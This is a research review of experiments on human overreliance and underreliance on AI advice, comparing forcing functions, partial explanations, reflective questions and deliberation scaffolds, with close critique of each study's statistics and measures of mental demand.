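A decision can be hard because it takes a lot of work or because several answers seem plausible. In the meal task, adding up the carbohydrates in 12 clearly visible ingredients is laborious, but a user can do it with enough time. However long they look at the photograph, though, they may not be able to tell whether a pale sauce contains flour or cream.

Zhang and colleagues used EEG to study decisions with several plausible answers. Thirty-four people identified the objects in 240 images with varying amounts of visual noise. They first answered without help within six seconds, then saw the AI's label and answered again. For half the images, they also saw a heat map of the areas that had most influenced the AI. The AI was right 80% of the time.

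The researchers used EEG recordings from the first, unaided look to sort each person's images into low and high workload. People's odds of resisting wrong advice were about a tenth as high on high-workload images (odds ratio 0.10; 95% interval 0.03 to 0.21). At that ratio, someone who resisted 90% of the wrong advice on low-workload images would resist about 48% on high-workload ones.

People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on low-workload images, but less accurate than the AI alone on high-workload images. The heat maps had no significant effect on either kind of image.

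The cost-benefit account correctly predicts more overreliance on harder images. It also predicts that explanations should help most on those images, but they didn't, probably because heat maps don't make the AI's answers easier to check. If the AI mistakes a cat for a dog, the map may highlight the animal's head, which is a sensible place to look for either animal.

That defense is reasonable, but if researchers infer how hard the advice was to check from whether people overrelied, the theory can fit any result. They need to measure that difficulty separately, for example by asking another group only to judge whether each piece of advice is right, and recording how long they take and how often they succeed. The experiment is also a weak test of whether people choose to save effort, because everyone had the same six seconds and couldn't spend longer on a difficult image.

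The result also doesn't mean that a scaffold that raises workload will increase overreliance. The EEG recordings identified images that a particular person found difficult before any advice appeared. Making someone look more carefully at a clear image might also raise their workload, but it wouldn't make the image more ambiguous.

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested ambiguity more directly with 200 people. Participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested an answer from the start, and about half of them also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against the suggestion.

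The researchers measured a biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about the person's profession when they had no AI. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular answer, the score is 1 − (*a* − 0.2) ÷ 0.8. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. A biography on which 92% agreed would score 0.1. The score reflects how obvious an answer seemed, so a biography that misled everyone in the same way would count as easy.

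People accepted far more wrong advice on difficult biographies than on easy ones. Highlights led people to accept less wrong advice on easy biographies, where the researchers had expected no difference. This benefit shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies people with highlights accepted slightly more wrong advice than people without them. The researchers suggest that people need to know the answer before they can use this kind of explanation to check the AI.

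The evidence for that pattern is modest. The effect of highlights changed with difficulty, but the change was only just significant (p = 0.039). When the researchers grouped the biographies as easy, medium or hard and adjusted for people's answers without AI, the highlights had no significant effect in any group. Among the 91 participants who completed an optional survey, neither difficulty nor highlights significantly affected how much they said they had thought about the AI's answer. If participants were weighing effort against benefit, they were probably unaware of it.

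Highlights therefore helped with the hardest mazes but the easiest biographies. Both results make sense if an explanation helps only when users can compare it with something they can judge for themselves. Users can see the walls of a maze, and when a biography is easy, they already know the profession and can see that the AI relied on the wrong word. When a biography is ambiguous, they have nothing to compare the highlights with. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) also cites an experiment in which explanations failed when the user was too uncertain.

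Studies of scaffolds should therefore report what made their cases hard. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), people often rely more on AI when a case is uncertain or the evidence conflicts, but most studies do not report how many of their cases were like that. The disagreement score is an easy way to report this if some people answer the cases without AI. A scaffold that sends users back to the evidence has a good chance of helping when cases are laborious, but may only slow users down when cases are ambiguous.

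### When agreement looks like a check

An aid can also make users think that someone has already done the checking. The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this. The AI judged each car's price once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both together. Every participant saw the combined judgment, and half also saw the two separate ones. The researchers expected people to look harder at a car when the separate judgments conflicted.

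The listings were chosen so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no indication that the overall verdict was correct.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdicts agreed, but were hidden** | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| **Verdicts agreed and were shown** | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| **Verdicts disagreed, but were hidden** | 68.8% | 53.8% |
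| **Verdicts disagreed and were shown** | 69.4% | 53.3% |

When people were shown that the verdicts agreed, they accepted more correct and incorrect advice alike, so they became more willing to accept advice but no better at telling which advice was right. Their accuracy on these listings rose by 3.8 points, but only because the AI was usually right. Showing people that the verdicts disagreed had almost no effect.

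People may have treated the agreement as two independent opinions, although both came from the same model and could share its mistakes. Under the cost-benefit account, the agreement looked like a check that took no effort. This behavior fits the account if people respond to how easy and reliable a check seems rather than to how informative it is.

Participants' trust in agreement may have been reasonable. In many systems, errors are more common when assessments conflict, and participants got no feedback on their performance, so they couldn't learn that this aid was different. The figures for wrong advice also come from only eight listings of each kind. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that more information about an AI's reasoning will make people more critical.

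The experiment provides no evidence that showing the separate verdicts made the task more or less demanding. After the last listing, participants rated mental demand, effort and frustration on five-point scales, and the researchers planned to average the three ratings as a measure of cognitive load, but the paper gives no result for this measure.

### Four routes to underreliance

Researchers have paid less attention to why people reject right advice. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) summarizes earlier studies as finding that forcing functions and similar measures reduce overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes similar results from a study of three interventions, and adds that some participants became more confident after relying on the AI badly. Overreliance can fall without appropriate reliance improving if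 users catch more wrong advice but also reject more right advice. A scaffold might cause this in at least four ways, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

#### Commitment to a first answer

A scaffold that makes people answer before seeing the advice gives them an answer to defend. Participants in the EEG experiment mostly kept their first answers on low-workload images, where they often missed chances to benefit from the AI's advice. In the analysis by Berger and colleagues, people also tended to keep their own answers when the AI was right.

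Neither finding proves that answering first was the cause, because neither comes from a comparison with people who saw the advice immediately. People may also have had good reasons to keep their first answers, since they were slightly more accurate than the AI on the low-workload images. The reanalysis by Schoeffer and colleagues is better evidence because it compared the two procedures and found lower final accuracy when people answered first.

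Working hard to reach an answer may make users more committed to it. David and colleagues discuss effort justification, the tendency to value a result more after working hard for it. If this applies to decisions, users should be more reluctant to switch when a scaffold asks them to write reasons for their first answer than when it asks for a single click. A researcher could test this by comparing how often users of each scaffold adopt correct advice that contradicts their first answer.

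Delaying the advice could have a milder version of the same effect. *Raising the Stakes* cites work in which a delay before the advice reduced anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever information comes first. But the delay also gives people time to become attached to their own answer.

#### Prompts that imply an error

Asking "What might the AI have missed here?" suggests that it has missed something. If the question appears on every case and the AI is right 80% of the time, the suggestion is wrong four times out of five.

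Warnings can still make users reject good advice even if they appear only on suspicious cases. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and the aid adds a warning to 12 of the 20 wrong suggestions and 16 of the 80 right ones. Wrong suggestions are three times as likely as right ones to carry a warning, but most suggestions with a warning (16 of 28) are still right. Users who rejected all of these and accepted the rest would get 76 answers right, compared with 80 if they ignored the warnings. The warnings help only if users treat them as a reason to check the suggestion.

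*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* summarizes the closest evidence, which comes from studies of second opinions. In one study, a second opinion that contradicted the AI made people rely on the AI less, whether or not the AI was right. In another, wide disagreement within a panel of AI advisers made people hesitate. A prompt is a weaker signal than an opposing opinion, so these results make it plausible that prompts lead users to reject good advice, but they don't show how common this is.

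In the used-car experiment, by contrast, visible disagreement had almost no effect. Participants still saw a clear overall verdict, and they were not told that the conflict should worry them. People also responded more selectively when the inconsistency was inside the explanation of a wrong answer. When a signal points to a specific flaw, users can check it instead of having to guess what a general hint of trouble means.

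#### Doubt about advice the user cannot check

A user who catches an AI in an obvious mistake may stop trusting it in cases where they can't tell whether it's right. If the aid mistakes rice for potatoes, a user may reasonably doubt its flavor similarity scores, which they can't verify. A scaffold that helps people notice mistakes could therefore make them reject correct advice on other cases or other parts of the same case.

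Several findings support parts of this route. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which people's rules for relying on an AI depended on how it performed when they were confident of the answer. They also cite a study in which mistakes on easy cases lowered people's opinion of the AI's accuracy more than mistakes on hard ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues withheld feedback during the main part of their experiments partly because people react strongly to seeing an algorithm make a mistake.

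But in both the EEG and biography experiments, people accepted more wrong advice as cases became harder, even though the AI had also made mistakes on easy ones. Their uncertainty about their own answers seems to have outweighed any doubt about the AI. We don't know whether a scaffold changes this. To find out, a researcher could show one group several obvious AI mistakes and the other none, then give both groups the same difficult cases with correct advice.

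Users are right to trust an AI's flavor scores less after it misidentifies rice if an AI that makes that mistake also tends to score flavor inaccurately. Their doubt becomes a problem when the two kinds of error are unrelated, or when they reject a score that they can't check but that is still better than their own guess.

#### Effort attached to consulting the AI

Some scaffolds make people do something to get the advice, such as clicking a button, and some people won't bother. The formula above suggests when. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points, the AI is right 80% of the time, and a user who would accept whatever it suggested is right 70% of the time without it. Opening the advice gains that user an average of 1 point per case, so it is worthwhile only if they would give up less than 1 point to avoid the effort. A user who feels almost certain will see no reason to open it. This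 does no harm if they are right, but an overconfident user can miss advice that would have corrected them.

In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva says that people typically abandon consumer and routine tools that are mentally demanding, even useful ones. Riva expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate the demands more. This is expert opinion rather than a measurement, but it fits the finding by Buçinca and colleagues that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

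People will also accept some inconvenience when they need help. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* cites evidence that they wait longer for an AI's advice on harder tasks. A small obstacle may therefore put people off AI advice mainly on easy tasks, where they lose least by working alone.

Logs should record unopened advice separately, because a user who never opened the advice has neither accepted nor rejected it. Suppose the AI makes 20 wrong suggestions, and users open 12 of them and accept six. They have accepted 50% of the wrong suggestions they saw, but dividing by all 20 gives an overreliance rate of 30%. The scaffold would then seem to have made users more critical, even if it only led them to open the advice less often.

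## Withholding, delaying or shortening the AI's answer

The best-known test of holding back an AI's answer is the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. Forcing functions reduced overreliance in that experiment, with some qualifications. Participants' ratings don't support the usual claim that the functions also made the task more demanding. The paper gives no direct figures for how often people turned down good advice.

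### The meal experiment

The researchers recruited 260 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded 49 who kept choosing to remove ingredients that weren't on the plate and 12 who had used only designs the paper doesn't cover, which left 199 participants.

Each participant worked through two blocks of 13 meals, with a different design in each block. The first meal in each block was practice, and the AI was wrong about three of the other 12. Two plain aids showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. The three scaffolds showed the same explanation on request, after the user's own answer, or after a 30-second wait. A sixth design had no AI.

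The main analysis compared the two plain aids as one group with the three scaffolds as another. The scaffolds didn't differ significantly from each other on any measure, but only about 44 people used each one. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or larger between scaffolds, so it doesn't show which of the three works best.

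The next table shows which ingredient people chose to remove when the AI had missed the main source of carbohydrates.

| | Right ingredient | The AI's wrong ingredient | Another wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 49% | – | – |
| **Plain aids** | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| **Scaffolds** | 27% | 48% | 26% |

Overreliance fell from 64% to 48%, and nearly all of the people who stopped following the AI found the right ingredient. But people with no AI still did far better on these meals. Accuracy was 41 percentage points lower with the plain aids than with no AI, and the scaffolds recovered 19 of those points.

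These figures cover only the first of the two choices. For the whole decision, including the replacement, agreement with the AI's wrong suggestion fell from 30% to 26%, but the drop was not statistically significant. People got the whole decision right in 9% of these meals with a scaffold, 3% with a plain aid and 18% with no AI.

Across all meals, counting both right and wrong advice, the scaffolds made no detectable difference compared with a plain aid. People found the main source of carbohydrates in 57% of meals with a scaffold, 56% with a plain aid and 42% on their own. The AI alone would have scored 75%. Buçinca and colleagues had predicted that forcing functions would improve overall performance, but they report that the results did not support this.

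### What happened to right advice

If people caught more of the AI's mistakes and were no more accurate overall, they probably lost something on the meals where the AI was right. The paper has no table or test of this, but its other figures allow an estimate. Three quarters of the meals came with right advice, so accuracy on those meals is the overall accuracy, minus a quarter of the accuracy on the others, divided by 0.75:

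- Plain aids: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75 = 0.72
- Scaffolds: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) ÷ 0.75 = 0.67

On these meals the right ingredient was also the AI's choice, so underreliance rose from about 28% to about 33%. But each estimate has a standard error of about 3 points, so a 5-point gap could easily be due to chance. The underreliance estimate also counts people who never clicked the button to see the AI's suggestion and so never rejected it.

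In rough estimates from the signal detection formulas, discrimination rises from about 0.2 with the plain aids to about 0.5 with the scaffolds, and the threshold rises from −0.47 to −0.20. If these estimates are right, the scaffolds made people somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong and somewhat more cautious about all of it. However, the estimated rise in discrimination is too imprecise to rely on.

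Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. A 5-point loss in accuracy when the advice is right and a 19-point gain when it is wrong cancel out if the AI is right about 79% of the time. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time, close to that, which would explain why overall accuracy barely changed. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same changes would lower overall accuracy by 2.6 points.

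### How demanding people found it

After each block, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | No AI | Plain aids | Scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I found this task difficult" | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "I trust this AI's suggestions for optimal replacement" | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

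The paper measures mental demand with the first statement. People found the task clearly harder without AI, and almost exactly as hard with the scaffolds as with the plain aids. Only complexity differed significantly between plain aids and scaffolds. People trusted and liked the scaffolds slightly less, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The scaffolds may still have added some mental demand. The standard errors imply a margin of about 0.3 points either way on the difference in difficulty, or 8 points on a 100-point scale, so a modest rise could have gone unnoticed. People may also think harder without rating the task as more difficult. And pooling could hide a difference between the scaffolds, since deciding alone before seeing the advice is surely more work than waiting through a delay. Still, the measured difference was −0.02, so this experiment doesn't support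 the claim that forcing functions increase mental demand.

The paper nevertheless concludes that people gave the least favorable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. That conclusion rests on correlations between ratings and performance. People who trusted and liked the system less did better when the AI was wrong. People who found the task more difficult were better at finding the main source of carbohydrates when the AI was wrong, and worse at it when the AI was right.

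Differences between people could produce this pattern even if the design had no effect. Someone who prefers to work things out alone will find the task harder, catch more of the AI's mistakes and miss more of its good suggestions, with or without a scaffold. The correlations therefore suggest that independent work is demanding and reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. They are poor evidence that a particular scaffold caused the demand. The comparison between groups is better evidence of a scaffold's effects, and the only clear drawback it found was that the system seemed more complex.

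The paper doesn't report how long people took with each design, but thirteen delays of 30 seconds add up to six and a half minutes, in a study that took 15 minutes on average.

### Need for cognition

Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing functions might mainly help people who already enjoy thinking, so they measured need for cognition with four questions and split the participants at the median score.

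| | High: plain | High: scaffold | Low: plain | Low: scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Followed the AI's wrong ingredient** | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| **Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong** | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| **Whole decision right when the AI was wrong** | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| **Difficulty (1 to 5)** | 2.50 | 2.70 | 3.27 | 2.96 |
| **Trust (1 to 5)** | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
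| **Would use frequently (1 to 5)** | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |

The researchers conclude that the scaffolds benefited people high in need for cognition more, because overreliance fell significantly and the whole decision improved significantly only in that group. But the paper reports no direct test of the difference between the groups, and a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other don't show that the groups differ. Both groups became significantly better at finding the right ingredient, by 21 points in one and 17 in the other.

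With the plain aids, people high in need for cognition (those who enjoy thinking) overrelied more than people low in it. The most likely reason is that the low group more often chose an option that was neither right nor the AI's suggestion (38% of the time, against 16% for the high group), which counts as a mistake but not as overreliance. The high group was also much better at the task in general, so the difference between the groups may partly reflect skill or attention.

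Trust and liking fell significantly with the scaffolds among people high in need for cognition, and not at all among the rest. This is a little surprising, since people high in need for cognition supposedly enjoy effort, but perhaps they felt they didn't need the scaffolds. Difficulty ratings didn't change significantly in either group. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that designers might use stricter scaffolds with people low in need for cognition, who seem to tolerate them. The idea is interesting but needs a test in which those people also make better decisions overall. Here they got the whole decision right in 21% of all meals with the scaffolds and 25% with the plain aids, which was not a significant difference.

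Later evidence about need for cognition is mixed. In a study of AI-assisted loan decisions, Cau and Spano found no significant differences in accuracy or cognitive load between people high and low in the trait. This is evidence against using the trait as a general predictor of who copes well with an AI, though the study didn't test forcing functions. Other thinking styles are no more reliable as predictors. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking were less accurate.

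### Advice on request in face matching

The closest thing to a replication is *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), which reports three preregistered experiments. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, as a border guard does with a passport. The advice came from a real face-recognition model, which judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. Participants knew that it could be wrong but not how often.

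Each experiment compared advice that appeared with the photographs against a version that held something back:

- In the first, 80 people judged 160 pairs. For half of the pairs, they had to press a key to see the AI's verdict of "match" or "mismatch".
- In the second, they could ask for a similarity rating, a percentage showing how alike the AI found the two faces.
- In the third, they answered alone, and the AI's verdict appeared only if it contradicted them.

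None of the three changed overall accuracy significantly. In the first experiment, people followed the AI's verdict more often when they had asked for it. This may be due more to the pairs they asked about than to the design, since people presumably ask when they are unsure, and an unsure person has good reason to follow an AI that is usually right. In the meal experiment, the researchers had described advice on request as a light form of forcing, but the face-matching result shows that it doesn't automatically make people follow the AI less, and suggests that it can make the advice they do see more persuasive.

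Similarity ratings had the opposite effect. People followed the advice less, and overrelied on it less, when they had to request the rating than when it was always on the screen. In the third experiment, people were less likely to follow advice that contradicted an answer they had already given, which fits the tendency to defend a first answer. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice, but not when they accepted correct advice.

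Kokje and colleagues conclude that holding advice back can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. That is a poor tradeoff here because the AI gives about 12 pieces of right advice for every wrong one, so rejecting 1% more of the right advice cancels the benefit of rejecting 12% more of the wrong advice. A border agency might still accept the tradeoff if missing an impostor is much worse than delaying an honest traveler, but it would need to justify that by comparing the consequences of the two errors.

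A strength of the experiments is that each person completed many trials, but few of these included wrong advice because the AI was so accurate. Each block of 40 pairs had only three with wrong advice, so each person in the first experiment saw six in each condition. The main outcomes, accuracy and agreement with the AI, don't show whether people found it a relief or a nuisance to work without the advice in view.

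### Showing part of the explanation

A designer can also give the answer immediately but withhold part of the explanation, leaving the user to work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, with 264 people finding shortest paths and 210 correcting text. People who saw a partial explanation overrelied less than people who saw none, but more than people who saw the full one.

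If leaving something out made people think, the partial explanation should have worked better than the full one, but it didn't. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest why. A full explanation can expose the AI's mistake, for example by showing a route that goes through a wall, and hiding part of the explanation may hide the mistake. Shortening an explanation makes more sense when the full version is long and persuasive but doesn't help anyone check the answer.

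Difficulty also mattered. De Jong (2026) recalls in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that participants engaged with the scaffold when they felt able to reason on their own and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. A partial explanation is therefore least likely to work in the cases where people most need to notice a mistake. The effect of need for cognition was similar to that in the meal experiment.

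A partial explanation could still be the better design if it took less effort to read or led people to reject correct advice less often. De Jong's summary has no figures for either outcome, so a designer choosing between the two versions should measure both outcomes.

### When the advice is a written answer

In the experiments described so far, the AI recommended an option, which people could accept or reject. Language models often supply text, which users can also edit. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, studied 34 employees of a large company who wrote replies to questions about staff policies, such as whether someone could use a company credit card for a private hotel booking. Each reply had to agree with a reference document of about 550 words. Good replies would later serve as training data for a chatbot.

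Participants did eight tasks each. The AI's draft was sound in four of them. In the other four, it answered the question plausibly but had no basis in the document. Each participant had one of three scaffolds, switched on for half of their tasks. One made them write their own reply before seeing the AI's. Another made them read the document first. The third highlighted the sentences in the document that most resembled the AI's draft.

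The made-up drafts lowered the quality of the final replies from 5.77 to 4.34, on a score built from six yes-or-no questions. The scaffolds didn't significantly reduce that damage or change how often people used made-up text. According to the paper's introduction, scaffolds improved quality overall, but that effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.079).

This is a weak test of the scaffolds, because there was little overreliance to reduce. Participants used something from the AI's draft in 92% of tasks where the draft was sound and in only 13% of those where it was made up. They had instructions to check the draft against the document, which was on the screen. With 34 people and so few errors, a useful scaffold could have shown no effect.

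The figures on underreliance are also hard to use because they conflict. Ashktorab and colleagues class 19 of the 34 participants as never using a sound draft, which would mean that at least 56% of the sound drafts went unused, but the other figure implies 8%.

The participants' replies are more informative than the averages. Some participants wrote a correct reply and then attached the AI's incorrect one. For example, one reply to the hotel question told the employee that they could use the company card, then explained how to book with a personal card. Another participant, who had to write a reply before seeing the AI's draft, first told the customer that they didn't have the information, but then replaced this with the draft's unfounded claim about losing benefits.

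The first of these replies is partly right and partly wrong, which a score that only records whether advice was accepted would miss. For written advice, researchers need to check the final text for errors carried over from the draft. The logs aren't enough, because in 45 of the 142 tasks where people used the AI's text, they never pressed the copy button.

The study also raises the possibility that using a scaffold on some cases increases reliance on the AI in others. When the scaffolds were off, people who had to write first on their other tasks used the AI's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% in the highlighting group. The researchers suggest that people were making up for the earlier effort. But the difference was not significant after correction (p = 0.091), and with about 11 people in each group, it may reflect different habits. If the effect is real, it would be a serious drawback,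 because many designers hope to save effort by using scaffolds only on selected cases. Testing for it requires a third group that never sees a scaffold.

The researchers asked participants about their mental load but don't report the ratings, so the only evidence on effort is participants' comments. One participant found it easier to edit someone else's work than to start from scratch, and others disliked reading the document on one page and then seeing it again on the next. People who disliked the highlighting complained that it marked irrelevant passages, which gave them the unhelpful extra work of reading and rejecting the marked passage before searching for the right one.

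### The results side by side

The table compares each aid with and without its scaffold, except for partial explanations. The underreliance figures for the meal task are the estimates calculated above.

| Scaffold | Overreliance | Underreliance | Mental demand | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Meals: on request, after own answer or after a wait (pooled)** | Fell from 64% to 48% | Rose from about 28% to 33%, possibly by chance | No detectable change (2.86 to 2.84 out of 5) | Not reported by design; the wait adds 30 seconds a case |
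| **Faces: verdict on request** | Unclear; people followed requested advice more often | Unclear | Not a main outcome | Not a main outcome |
| **Faces: similarity rating on request** | Fell | Rose | Not a main outcome | Not a main outcome |
| **Faces: verdict only after a conflicting answer** | Fell | Rose | Not a main outcome | Not a main outcome |
| **Partial explanation** | Lower than with none, higher than with a full one | Not in de Jong's summary | Not in de Jong's summary | Not in de Jong's summary |
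| **Written replies: write first, read first or highlights (pooled)** | No detectable change | No detectable change | Rated but not reported; comments only | Logged but not reported |

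## Asking users questions or requiring a plan

Unlike a delay, which only gives users time to think, a question can tell them what to think about, for instance by asking what the AI has taken for granted. A required plan makes users decide what they want before the AI produces anything. Both should direct effort to where it is needed, but they also give users more to read and answer. Four recent studies tested scaffolds of this kind, but only two give usable results on reliance.

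### Reflective questions about a meal

In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) showed 108 people 20 pairs of meals and asked which meal in each pair would keep blood sugar steadier in someone with type 2 diabetes. People chose alone, chose again after seeing the AI's suggestion, and chose a third time with one of six kinds of support, each given to 18 people. One group got AI-written questions about how the ingredients might raise or control blood sugar. The other groups got a written explanation, labels on the photographs, confidence figures, a chart comparing their past accuracy with the AI's, or a request to state how confident they and the AI were.

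There was much room for the questions to improve how people used the AI's suggestions. The AI was wrong in 486 of the 2,160 decisions. With only the plain suggestion, people who had started with the right answer switched to the AI's wrong one 46% of the time, and people who had started with the wrong answer switched to the AI's right one 42% of the time. They were therefore no more likely to switch when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

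It is unclear whether the questions changed people's ability to follow right suggestions and reject wrong ones. Chen and colleagues write in one place that the questions significantly improved this ability and in another that they reduced it, and they give no figures for either statement. Accuracy did not rise significantly in the questions group (p = 0.302).

The paper also gives each kind of support an "explanation information load", which is easy to mistake for a measure of effort. Chen and colleagues calculated it from the display. For a chart it is the logarithm of the number of components, and for a written explanation it is the logarithm of the text's length. The questions scored highest, at 1.97, while the chart and the confidence figures scored lowest, at 0.60. (The formulas specify base-2 logarithms, which would give a chart with four bars a score of 2. The reported 0.60 is the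 base-10 logarithm of 4.)

This score uses no data from users, so everyone with the same display gets the same score, even someone who ignores the questions. A short question that takes a minute of hard thought can also score lower than a long one with an obvious answer.

Chen and colleagues measured felt effort by asking participants to rate how mentally demanding it was to pick the right meal. They combined this rating with a rating of how consistent the AI's choices seemed, and the combined score did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.262). A high score could mean a demanding task or a consistent AI, so the result would have been hard to interpret even if the groups had differed.

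The study's text and tables also disagree about which condition produced some results, so the condition labels are worth checking before citing it. The text reports significant falls in trust (p = 0.032) and complexity (p = 0.008) among people who got the questions. The tables list those figures under the performance chart and show no significant change in either measure for the questions group. Ratings of ease and usefulness have the same problem, with the questions scoring 5.3 out of 7 in the table and 3.9 in the text.

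Even with the right labels, the complexity result would need careful interpretation. The scale ran from 1 for "very complex" to 7 for "very simple", so a lower score means people found the aid more complex, but Chen and colleagues interpret it as less complex. The "before" ratings also concerned AI tools participants had used in the past, so the comparison is between different systems.

The study's main weakness is its size. With only 18 people per group, it could reliably detect only differences of nearly a full standard deviation. The questions also came late, after people had answered twice. One participant, who had to rate confidence instead of answering questions, said they had already decided by then.

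### Discussing the reasons with an AI

In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) let people argue with the AI about the reasons for its advice. Participants predicted whether applicants would get into a US graduate program, based on about ten attributes such as grades, test scores and country. People in the deliberation group first rated how much each attribute raised or lowered the applicant's chances. The AI then showed its own ratings, and participants could discuss any differences with it in a chat.

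This lets a user accept part of the AI's reasoning. The AI in the study treated being from the US as adding 11 percentage points to an applicant's chances, a bias it learned from its training data. A user could challenge that and still agree with how the AI weighed the applicant's grades.

The AI's ratings could change too. Each new rating was a weighted average of the AI's rating and the user's. The AI's rating had more weight when the AI was more certain, and the user's had more when a language model judged their argument to be stronger. Suppose the AI rates an applicant's grades at +13 points and the user rates them at −5. If the AI's certainty and the user's argument both score 0.8, the two ratings count equally and the AI's new rating is +4. Researchers studying such a system need to state whether they measure reliance on the AI's first suggestion or its last, because a user can persuade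 the AI to abandon correct advice as well as incorrect advice.

Ma and colleagues compared two groups that used an AI. One group of 48 people deliberated, while the other 51 people made a prediction, saw the AI's recommendation and ratings, and then made a final prediction. A third group of 54 had no AI. Both AI groups answered before seeing any advice, so comparing them shows the effect of rating the attributes and discussing them, beyond the effect of answering first.

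| | Explanation only | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| **Overreliance** | 65% | 47% |
| **Underreliance** | 29% | 32% |
| **Accuracy** | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| **Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing** | 51% | 23% |

The fall in overreliance and the rise in accuracy were significant, but the small rise in underreliance was not. In a rough signal detection estimate from these averages, discrimination rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 and the acceptance threshold rose from −0.47 to −0.20. People became generally more cautious about the AI's advice, but they also seem to have become better at telling when it was wrong.

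Deliberation may still have made people reject more good advice. The standard deviations imply a 95% interval for the change in underreliance of roughly −9 to 15 points. People also switched to the AI's answer less than half as often, as one might expect if they became attached to opinions they had just set out in detail.

Rating every attribute, rather than the discussion, may have raised accuracy. The ratings could have improved people's first answers, and sticking to better first answers would also make people more accurate. Testing a group that rated the attributes but had no chat would show how much each part contributed. This matters to designers because the ratings need only a form, while the chat needs a language model and more of the user's time.

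Ma and colleagues chose applicants who were hard to judge, so the AI was right about half the time, compared with 80% on its full test set. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 80% of the time, the benefit would shrink from about 7 points of accuracy to about 1, and it would disappear if the AI were right about 86% of the time. Every participant also judged the same four applicants and received wrong advice on about two of them, so the results may depend heavily on those cases.

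Ma and colleagues measured load with three seven-point items on how mentally demanding the decision process was, how complex it was and how hard people had to work. The last item covers physical as well as mental work. The design adds a lot of work, since people had to rate about ten attributes per applicant before they saw any advice. The researchers also paid the deliberation group bonuses based on how long the study took them.

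### Questions about the AI's plan

For longer tasks, language models often show a plan of the steps they propose to follow. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about such plans help people notice faults. They had 214 people review AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing tasks, including a library notice, a report on product reviews and a news summary. Three of the plans had a planted fault (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant extra steps), which carried over into the draft.

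The groups differed in what they did between reading the draft and giving their final verdict:

- **Assumptions (45 people):** They picked at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed, either from a list or in their own words.
- **What-if (50 people):** They picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- **Both (59 people):** They answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
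- **No questions (60 people):** They clicked a button to proceed.

Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft. The researchers counted accepting a faulty plan or draft as overreliance and rejecting a sound one as underreliance.

Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions question and highest with the what-if question, a significant difference (p = 0.008). But neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. Ghosh and colleagues describe the assumptions question as the most effective way to reduce overreliance, but the comparison shows only that it did better than the what-if question. The reported statistics also imply that the test treated 285 judgments from 95 people as if each had come from a different person, which makes the p-value too small and the difference less certain.

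Underreliance was highest among people who got no questions and lowest among those who got the assumptions question, but none of the differences were significant. The results therefore don't suggest that questions made people reject good drafts, which should slightly reassure designers who worry that a question implies an error. However, participants could earn a bonus for good feedback, so every group had a reason to look for faults.

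Load also did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.39), based on the average of the five NASA-TLX items other than physical demand, which people rated after each task. The questionnaire could detect large differences, since people rated the very short library notice as less demanding than every other task. But it may have missed a modest difference between the groups, and the researchers did not run an equivalence test.

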